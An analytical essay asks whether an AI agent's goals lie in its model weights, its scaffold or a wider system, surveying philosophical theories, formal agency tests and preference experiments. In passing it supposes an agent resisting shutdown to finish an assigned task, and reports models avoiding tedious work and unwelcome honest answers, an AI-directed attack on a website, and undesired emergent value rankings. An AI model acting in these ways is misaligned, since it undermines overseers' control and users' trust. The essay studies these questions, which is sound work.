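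Suppose the invoice agent has paid a thousand bills on time from a well-funded account. Then the account runs out, and the agent can pay the next bill on time only by taking money from the payroll account. An observer who attributes the goal "pay on time" might expect it to take the money. Another might attribute "pay on time by the usual means" and expect it to stop and ask. Both descriptions fit all thousand earlier payments.

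In reply, jbkjr proposed the stricter requirement that the attribution also predict behaviour in new kinds of situation. Making such an attribution would require some knowledge of the processes that produce the behaviour, such as the system's architecture and the tendencies its training favours. Shah agreed. The intentional stance can therefore still define what a goal is, but past behaviour alone doesn't justify much confidence about new conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal states, partly because of such limits.

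### Goals as internal states

Representationalists hold that a system has a goal if some state inside it represents an outcome and guides its actions towards that outcome. The marble has no such state, but a torpedo might if a signal in its guidance system stands for the ship's direction and controls the rudder.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme for finding propositional attitudes in AI systems. These are attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards a proposition, for example that the supplier has received the money. Finding them requires identifying both the proposition and the attitude. Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to identify the proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters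 too, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most important attitudes. A simple log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, an 80% credence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The proposal adapts an older philosophical project called radical interpretation. Donald Davidson tried to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, whereas David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the person. Lewis's version was a thought experiment, since nobody has that much information about a brain. Researchers can come close to having it for an AI system because they can inspect the weights and activations (the temporary numbers the network computes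 as it processes an input).

We would still need a theory connecting those numbers to what they represent. Chalmers describes two common principles. Under the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a cell in the visual system represents an edge if it fires when an edge is present. Under the second, a state represents something because of how the system uses it. Use is more important for goals. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when its actions would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

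Goals are harder than beliefs to read from a network. To train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, researchers need to know the right answers. They can check which squares of a game board hold black pieces, but they have no independent record of the model's goals. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes statements of its goals, but Chalmers noted in January 2025 that such text often misdescribes the processing behind it. He expected the research programme of reading such states from networks to take decades.

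### A goal written in a file

Chalmers distinguishes between lasting and active attitudes. Your belief that Paris is the capital of France is a lasting one, because you hold it even when you are asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode lasting attitudes and its activations would encode active ones. This seems to support the view that an agent's lasting goals are in its weights.

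But an agent has another place to keep lasting information. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents that record their observations and plans as sentences in a "memory stream", and argues that an agent's beliefs are most plausibly sentences in that memory. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's lasting goal could be the line "pay every valid invoice on time" in its system prompt. The goal would become active when the scaffold puts the line into the context and the model responds to it.

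*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions that an internal state must meet to be a belief, and one of them is that the system typically uses the state to help produce its output. A similar condition for goals would exclude an old instruction that the model always ignores, or a line in a file that the scaffold never loads. Representationalism by itself therefore doesn't favour the weights. The goal is wherever the state that guides the system is, and this could be partly in a file and partly in the network that reads it.

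Rajcic and Søgaard also object to this theory. One objection is that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so a method that finds the goal in one network may fail in another. They tested this with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

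The experiment is weak evidence about agents. A network that sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal, even by the minimal definition of returning to an outcome after disturbances. The test also examined raw weights, while many interpretability methods examine activations. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used might explain the failure, although they think the cause is deeper.

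Their examples from animals are more difficult for representationalists. A mouse might learn to find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on the yellow things around it being cheese. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as showing that the mice don't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If the invoice agent worked like this, a search for a state meaning "the supplier has received payment on time" might find nothing, even though the agent reliably pursued that outcome.

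Chalmers has a partial answer to each example. An interpreter can include facts about the environment, such as what the yellow things are, or use a rougher description like "the yellow stuff around here". For Chalmers, generalized attitudes also include representations that aren't like sentences, such as a mouse's mental map. A state that tracks progress might qualify, since progress is always towards something. The drawback is that "goal" then covers so much that Chalmers accepts even a thermostat has goals in this broad sense, although it may have no mind.

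### Goals and self-maintenance

Organisational theorists think a thermostat's goal belongs to the person who set it, not to the thermostat. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the simplest agency to a protocell, a primitive precursor of the living cell, which interacts with its surroundings to stay alive. If these interactions fail, the protocell ceases to exist, so it has a standard of success that no designer had to supply.

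Barandiaran sets three conditions for agency:

1. Individuality. There must be an identifiable system that does the acting.
2. Causal asymmetry. The system must be the source of what it does. Jumping qualifies, but being blown over by the wind does not.
3. Normativity. The system must act according to some goal or norm. An epileptic seizure starts inside a person, but it isn't an action.

Many non-living things maintain some order. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below forms regular circulating cells, and their motion helps sustain the pattern. Barandiaran sees this as a rudimentary kind of self-organisation, well short of agency. Living things go further, because their parts have different functions that together keep the whole going. Barandiaran calls this organisational emergence. The term refers to how a system holds together, regardless of whether we could have predicted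 its behaviour.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models. A model fails the first because it isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. It partially fails the second because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions, and it fails the third because it generates no goals or norms of its own. They describe a model like ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks", which can carry out purposefully structured tasks without having purposes itself.

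Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent. Organisms make their own parts and can therefore set their own goals, the first of which is to stay alive. An algorithm always gets its goals from outside, even when training makes this hard to see, and it acts on behalf of a person or organisation.

If these accounts are right, we shouldn't expect to find a goal of the agent's own in the weights or the scaffold. The goal "pay on time" belongs to the manager. It might also belong to the company, since Barandiaran counts human organisations among the clearest examples of self-maintaining systems. The invoice agent would then serve the company's goal roughly as a kidney serves a body. This supports one version of the claim that goals belong to the wider system, but only where that system is organised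 well enough to sustain itself, which a loose collection of people and tools is not.

The case against a whole agent system having real goals is weaker than the case against a bare model having them. The invoice agent's past activity affects it through the notes in its memory file, although the agent still depends on people for its servers, electricity and repairs. An agent that earned money and paid for its own computing would be a harder case, because organisational theorists would have to decide whether self-maintenance requires making one's own parts, as Jaeger believes, or only obtaining what one needs to continue.

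### Does self-maintenance matter to risk?

A torpedo can't repair itself and didn't choose its target, but it can still sink a ship. If the invoice agent tends to pay forged invoices, the company loses the same amount whether or not philosophers think the agent has goals of its own. For anyone trying to prevent harm, the important facts seem to be what outcome a system pushes towards and how well it overcomes obstacles.

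Jaeger argues that because AI lacks true agency, people should discuss the dangers of current, narrow AI and not the very unlikely emergence of real artificial agents. This doesn't follow. In the Hugging Face incident that Levine describes, the attacking agents got their goal from another AI agent. Jaeger could trace that goal back to the people who built and ran the systems, but its origin made no difference to the site under attack.

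Jaeger also links self-manufacture to ability, arguing that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. Barandiaran and Almendros, who share much of Jaeger's biological approach, report that language models can explain jokes and interpret funny images. Systems without a metabolism can evidently handle at least this much ambiguity.

An organisational theorist can deny that machines are agents and still think they are dangerous, as Barandiaran and Almendros do. They warn that views which attribute most of the risk to people believing the hype overlook what the systems can do. They also think that people and models can together produce new forms of agency, which a study of the model alone would miss.

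An AI system could resist being turned off even if, as Jaeger says, machines lack the basic goal of staying alive that makes organisms avoid death. Continuing to run would serve the goal it was assigned. For example, an agent assigned to pay an invoice on Thursday can't do so if it is switched off on Wednesday. Whether a given agent acts on this reasoning is a matter for experiment.

Self-maintenance is more relevant to who has a stake in the goal. If the company pays late, it may lose a supplier or even go bankrupt. On the organisational view, late payment isn't bad for the software. This difference matters for responsibility, and perhaps for whether we owe anything to the system, but it doesn't help us identify which component to correct when payments go wrong.

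### Agency in degrees

Some of the disagreement arises because the three theories apply the word "agent" to different things. Dung proposes replacing the single question of whether a system is an agent with five questions, each answered by degree. A system could do well on some of these dimensions and badly on others, so there may be no definite answer to which of two systems has more agency. The table applies the dimensions to the invoice agent. Dung supplies the judgments about the bare model's goal, its need for a prompt and its lack of efficacy, and the other entries follow from the example.

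| Dimension | What it covers | Bare model | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking and maintaining certain outcomes | Can be predicted as aiming at accurate text prediction | Pays on time despite errors and unusual formats |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted; learning about the world | Waits for a prompt | Starts from a calendar rule; keeps notes |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Outputs only text | Sends payments through a tool |
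| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Limited to one output | Can allow for a slow bank days ahead |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and being able to reflect on them | Disputed | Disputed |

Goal-directedness has levels. For the minimal level, Dung adopts Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal helps us to predict, understand or control the system. A higher level requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose the action with the best expected result. A system that has only learned to repeat successful actions doesn't reach this level. If paying a supplier's invoices suddenly began to harm the supplier, an agent acting from habit would keep paying until it learned otherwise, whereas one that represented the outcome could stop at once. Interpretationism can therefore be right about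 the minimal level and representationalism about the higher one.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that a threshold for agency is still necessary, because people treat an agent differently from something that merely resembles one. People trust agents and give them responsibility, whereas they merely rely on machines. Their threshold requires that a system's abilities, its surroundings, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual always influence its actions and goals. It doesn't require life or consciousness. They conclude that language models don't yet meet this threshold, but a system combining a model with memory and additional modules might.

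A company deciding whether to let software make payments unsupervised needs a yes-or-no answer. It could base that answer on particular dimensions, such as efficacy and planning, without settling whether the software is an agent. But it would first have to decide which system to assess. The invoice agent has some efficacy with the payment tool connected, but the same weights have none without it. Dung's five dimensions include no rule for where to draw the system's boundary.

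## Can a formal test show where an agent begins and ends?

Researchers have proposed formal tests for recognising agents and measuring how strongly they pursue goals. If only the model, the agent system or something larger passed such a test, that would be strong evidence of where the goal belongs. Two of the best-developed tests build on Dennett's intentional stance. In one, an experimenter changes the system's environment and checks whether the system adapts its behaviour. In the other, the experimenter measures how well a supposed goal predicts the system's choices.

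### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

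The test uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (*D*), lands on a square (*X*), and gets cheese or doesn't (*U*), so the arrows run *D* → *X* → *U*. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

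A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second node for each variable, representing the rule that sets its value. The mechanism of *X* is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of *U* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse learns that we usually put the cheese on the left, it starts going left. It should also reverse its choice if the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. Arrows therefore run from both of the other mechanisms to the decision rule.

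Some of these arrows show what the mouse is after, and others show only what it uses to get there. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* "terminal" if it passes two checks:

1. Cut *W* off from everything it affects. *V*'s rule must still respond to changes in *W*'s mechanism, which suggests that *W* matters for its own sake.
2. Cut *V* off from everything it affects. *V*'s rule must now stop responding, which suggests that it was responding for the sake of some effect.

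A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility (something the agent tries to bring about) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The cheese passes both checks. The mouse's position fails the first, because the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice if its position no longer affected the chance of cheese.

The invoice agent allows a similar experiment. Suppose bank transfers begin to take three days instead of arriving at once, and the agent starts requesting payments three days earlier. It might be trying to get the money there on time, or it might only be trying to avoid complaints. To test this, we arrange that suppliers never complain, even about late payments, and make sure the agent knows. If it still requests payments earlier when transfers are slow, timely arrival matters to it apart from avoiding complaints. This helps distinguish between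 goals that fit the same behaviour, but only for outcomes the experimenter has thought to include.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that they can respond to every change the experimenter makes. The second assumption is hard to satisfy when a model's weights are fixed.

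### Can a frozen model adapt by reading?

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent by their definition, because it doesn't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Likewise, they say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent, because it is frozen, but the policy together with its training process is.

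Applied strictly, this would put the boundary of the invoice agent around the model and the developers who trained it. But thermostats can't read. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell humans about a change in natural language, after which they usually adapt, and we can tell a language model in the same way. The slower bank could affect the invoice agent by several routes:

| How the news arrives | What changes | Smallest system that adapts |
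|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Nothing | None |
| The scaffold adds a notice to the context | The context | The model, if something outside it supplies the notice |
| The agent sees late arrivals and writes a note for next week | The stored text | The agent system |
| Developers retrain the model | The weights | The model with its training process |

Whether the notice in the context changes the *policy* depends on what we mean by the word. The weights fix the model's response to every possible context. If the policy is that whole mapping, the notice is only one more input, and nothing has adapted. If the policy is the agent's rule for scheduling payments this week, the notice did change it. In the graph, we can draw the notice either as an ordinary variable that the model observes or as part of what sets the decision rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024)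 criticises the procedure on this point, because it doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The paper shows that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when someone draws the mechanism nodes.

The narrower meaning of "policy" seems better here. On the broader one, a person who hears that the bank is slow and pays early hasn't adapted either, since their brain was already disposed to respond to such news. So a frozen model can pass the test by reading a notice about the change, though it may not actually do so. The wording of the notice matters, because "pay three days early" would test only obedience, whereas "transfers now take three days" leaves the model to work out what to do. The second check needs a notice too, perhaps that the bank will hold every transfer until the end of the month, whatever date the agent requests. If the agent still changes the dates it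 requests when transfer times change, it isn't doing so to affect when the money arrives.

The agent system can discover the change through its tool results and memory, but the bare model has no way to do so. Both can pass the test, though the model needs help to pass.

### One agent or two?

The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of the thermometer's readings. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If it omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits only correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. None of these graphs is wrong, since each describes part of how people design thermometers.

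The number of agents can also change with the graph's level of detail. In a training method called actor-critic, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the best prediction. A detailed graph contains two agents: an actor that seeks high predictions and a critic that seeks accurate ones. A coarser graph of the same system contains one agent, which seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate. Similarly, an invoice system in which one model proposes payments and another approves them could be two agents or one.

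A harder case is a human and a robot that share a single utility. The procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent because it groups decisions by the outcome they serve. Kenton and colleagues regard this result as an error. The procedure would also merge the manager and the invoice agent if both wanted suppliers paid on time. This can't count as evidence that goals belong to the wider system, because the procedure would merge any two agents with the same goal.

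### How well does a goal predict the choices?

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It applies to ordinary causal graphs, without mechanism nodes. For a policy π and a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome, it is

MEG(π) = max E [ Σ ( log π\*(*D* | observations) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, each with *n* options, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The policy π\* is a model of a system pursuing *U* at some level of competence. Many policies achieve the same average utility, and π\* is the most random of them, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it achieves *U*. The maximum is taken over levels of competence, to find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.

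MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues *U* than by guessing at random. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A system that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always takes the better of two options scores one bit per decision. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases if we want to distinguish avoiding a goal from pursuing it.

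Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it, because more policies do well when the target is large. In one experiment, the best policy in a small grid with a cliff along one edge scored 37.8 nats (about 1.44 bits each) when the goal was a single square, and between about 17 and 21 when the goal covered more squares.

### A single choice and a retry

Suppose a model must choose between two actions, one of which serves the goal. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements of a real agent. The model picks the goal action 90% of the time. The best π\* also picks it 90% of the time, so the score is

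0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½ = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

Now suppose the scaffold checks each choice before carrying it out. If the choice is wrong, the scaffold runs the model once more and accepts the second answer. With a perfect check and independent attempts, the agent system fails only when the model errs twice, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The system picks the goal action the other 99% of the time and scores about 0.92 bits. The model, with the same weights, still scores 0.53 bits on any single call.

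The comparison shows that the score belongs to whatever we draw the boundary around. It doesn't show that the extra 0.39 bits come from a goal that the parts lack. The check has to distinguish the goal action from the other one, so whoever wrote it put information about the goal into the scaffold. We can see how much work the check does by replacing the model with a coin:

| System | Picks the goal action | Score |
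|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Model, check and one retry | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| Coin alone | 50% | 0 bits |
| Coin, check and one retry | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| Coin, check and nine retries | 99.9% | 0.99 bits |

A system that chooses by coin flip, with a good check and enough retries, outscores the model with one retry. Everything that favours the goal in that system is in the scaffold. An excellent model with no check could reach the same score because of its weights alone, so a high score for the whole agent system could come from either the scaffold or the weights.

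Real retries would probably help less. A model that misreads an invoice may well misread it again, and if it repeated all its mistakes, the system would stay at 90%. A check also can't prevent a wrong payment if it runs after the money has left the account.

The boundary also determines which outcomes we can measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, so the invoice agent's model scores zero for payments until someone connects the payment tool. The mouse scores zero for its black hole under the same rule, although Rajcic and Søgaard think whether such a mouse has a goal depends on what we take the world to contain.

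Measuring the model against its own text doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the test too easy. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the top score, since some utility function will favour exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. A useful measurement needs an outcome further from the text, and for most agents that means including the scaffold and tools.

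However, MEG is poor at distinguishing a distant outcome from the steps that lead to it. If a decision is connected to a later outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. For example, an agent whose goal is to get a supplier paid can score just as high for getting a request to the bank. Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which cuts the link between the step and the outcome, is better suited to telling them apart.

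MEG also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining their measure with interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might fix this, but they leave it to future work.

### Unable or not trying?

In the retry example, the model's 10% of errors could come from lack of ability or lack of effort, and MEG doesn't distinguish between them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their measure is

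GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, even if it fails at the task. If the model can reach at most 90% and does so, its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1. An agent system that can reach at most 99% and does so also scores 1. On this measure, the retry might have added ability but no goal-directedness.

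The hard part is finding out what a system could do if it tried. To estimate this, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into subtasks and tested each model on those separately. The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring action that gave a slightly different answer each time but could be repeated any number of times. In another, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the software changed a fifth of its actions at random and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. They then used each model's subtask errors to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it worked just as carefully as it had on the subtasks.

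Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't, and built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but encouragement didn't eliminate the shortfall.

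These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the fact that it was roughly the same on all four main tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this to suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The consistency gives some support for locating goal-directedness in the weights, but they tested only models without elaborate scaffolds. A scaffold that prevented building until the model had measured each block five times would probably raise the scores of the models that measured too little, and might change the order. They also measured only how hard the models pursued a goal stated in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

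### What watching an agent can't reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we may not be able to predict what an agent will do in a new setting, even under assumptions that should make prediction easy. The paper assumes that we know what the agent is trying to achieve, that it chooses the best action by its own model of the world, and that this model is right about what its actions do in the setting where we observe it.

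Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows the exact results of both among its current patients. Suppose we then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything anyone has observed. In one, the first treatment helps 20% of the new patients and the second helps 80%. In the other, the first helps 80% and the second helps 40%. The AI could be using either model, so we can't tell from its past choices which treatment it will prefer.

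An AI's past behaviour sometimes rules out an action, and this is more likely when the new condition was already common in the old setting. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that some part of its world has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

They also consider an AI that has learned a substitute for the intended goal. Without some assumption about how the two are related, we can again infer nothing from its behaviour about its choices in new settings. If the substitute agrees with the intended goal at least 90% of the time when the intended measure indicates health, we can put limits on the AI's preferences, but in the medical example those limits are too wide to rule out either treatment.

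These results don't depend on how the system works inside, so they apply to both a model and a whole agent system. Moving the boundary from one to the other changes which behaviour we have to observe, but it doesn't remove the limits. Experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if we could design its environments and the agent saw everything relevant and both maximised its utility and generalised perfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

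### Newer rules for the boundary

More recent work deals with the boundary directly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we choose one and decide what counts as the source of an action, a meaningful goal and adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective. The objection seems too strong. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, there is a right answer. The 2026 paper proposes that only systems with the highest of three kinds of information processing can be agents. Because this is only a necessary condition, it could exclude some candidates, but if a model and the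 agent system around it both met it, it couldn't show which was the agent.

If we draw the boundary at the text interface between model and scaffold, which seems natural, we still have to decide which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines agents and environments by the signals they exchange, and notes that swapping actions with observations turns an agent into an environment and vice versa. The model receives contexts and returns text, while everything else, including the scaffold, the bank and the manager, receives text and returns contexts. By this definition, we could call either side the agent.

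*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes to calculate the boundary. The outside world must influence the inside only through the boundary. Among the boundaries that meet this condition, we choose the one that, together with a description of the internal states, maximises the theory's measures of intelligence and consciousness. The model has a boundary that qualifies, since everything reaches it through its context. The agent system could have one too, made up of its connections to the bank and the manager. The choice would then depend on the two measures, and anyone who rejected them would have no reason to accept the result.

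In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) look for a structure that the system creates itself. A living cell, for example, compresses its detailed state into a few larger-scale variables, which then constrain the details. Horibe and Suzuki think that layers in language models do some of this compressing, and they list effective information as one way to check for it. But they distinguish artificial systems from living ones because people assign the artificial systems' objectives, so this criterion doesn't identify a boundary around goals that belong to the invoice agent itself.

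Other writers settle the question by definition. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a model's parameters together with its scaffold, because the two jointly determine what it does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts Kenton and colleagues' definition into "functional agency", which a whole system can have. Both definitions are sensible for studying agent systems, but they can't be evidence that the goal belongs to the system rather than the model.

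To assign legal liability, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. But we wanted a boundary in order to say whose goal it was, and this test requires us to know the goals before we can draw the boundary. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) instead requires that an observer can distinguish an agent from its environment by their causal effects, and doubts that agents built on language models have a clear enough identity.

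Whether an agent has changed itself can depend on where the boundary is drawn. *Dalek* (2026), which describes an alternative design for agents, points out that in the usual design, a model with software around it, the claim that an agent "manages and modifies itself" has no definite truth value until someone draws the boundary. Suppose the invoice agent writes a small program that sorts invoices by due date, and the scaffold then runs it every morning. The agent has modified itself if it is the whole agent system, but if it is only the model, it has made a tool.

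## What is the evidence that goals are stored in a model's weights?

In one sense everything an agent does comes from its model's weights, since different weights would produce different text. The claim that goals are stored in the weights is stronger, because it implies that any goals that come from training should go wherever the weights go. If the invoice agent's model tends to favour large suppliers, it should do so in another company's scaffold too, under a system prompt that never mentions supplier size.

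The best evidence that a goal is stored in the weights would be a tendency that comes from training, survives changes of prompt and scaffold, and leads the model to try new means when the usual ones fail. The last condition is needed because a trained tendency can persist across prompts and scaffolds without being a goal. A model might end every letter with "Kind regards", but if a template left no room for the phrase, it probably wouldn't try another way to include it.

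### Looking for a goal inside the network

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in grids with walls. They gave it the whole map as text, told it to reach a goal square one step at a time, and compared each step with the best possible one. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. But rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success didn't depend on one layout.

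The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. The best probes identified the contents of a square about 70% of the time. They also located the goal roughly, but tended to spread it over neighbouring squares. The maps decoded from these probes accounted for many of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Another probe, applied after the reasoning, predicted the model's next step 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

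The researchers found that the model represents the goal square, but the prompt had given its location. If the square moves to another corner, the weights stay the same. The weights must contain whatever allows the model to read a map and head for a marked square, but not this goal, just as a taxi driver doesn't know your destination before you give the address. The evidence that the model uses these representations is also weak. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, the model's choices changed only if they replaced them at every layer at once.

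One result suggests that goals can be stored in the weights. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it collected the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted steps were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt. They didn't retrain the model to check. The system prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have made the key seem relevant. A simple test would be to call the key a pebble. If the model then ignored it, the behaviour probably came from what the model had learned about keys.

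### Preferences that the prompt doesn't supply

Another approach is to leave the goal out of the prompt and see what the model chooses. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

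They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the mean for *x* is one point higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

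A model's choices are coherent when one set of utilities predicts nearly all of them. Incoherent choices produce cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to £100, and £100 to a parrot. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples of options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

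No developer would have wanted some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues call these value systems emergent, meaning that nobody explicitly programmed them and that they become more coherent as models grow. This is a claim about what developers foresaw, so it doesn't imply ontological emergence.

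Because the prompts expressed no preference between the outcomes, the rankings must come largely from the weights. It is less clear that the rankings amount to goals. A model that answers "A" doesn't have to act on its answer, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a shorter or longer version of the same job. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues note that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, so an aversion to tedium is not an obvious result of what developers trained for.

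Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. A model could have such a disposition and still do nothing to get its preferred task unless someone offered it a choice.

The form of the question may also create some of the consistency. A forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference, which is why *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares it with a version that also allows "equal preference" and "depends". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. If a ranking changes with the wording, the context helps produce it.

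If a model's preferences were also its goals, we would expect it to work harder for outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They estimated how each model ranked various outcomes, such as policies or saving lives in different countries. These estimates predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. This outcome was near either the top or the bottom of the model's ranking. A panel of AI judges, who didn't see the promise, compared the pieces. Those written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

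The models could have done better work, since the pieces they wrote when the prompt urged them to make an effort beat the ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. The promise may have had no effect because the sponsor was obviously imaginary. But on this evidence, a coherent ranking shows how a model answers a certain kind of question and doesn't show what it will work towards.

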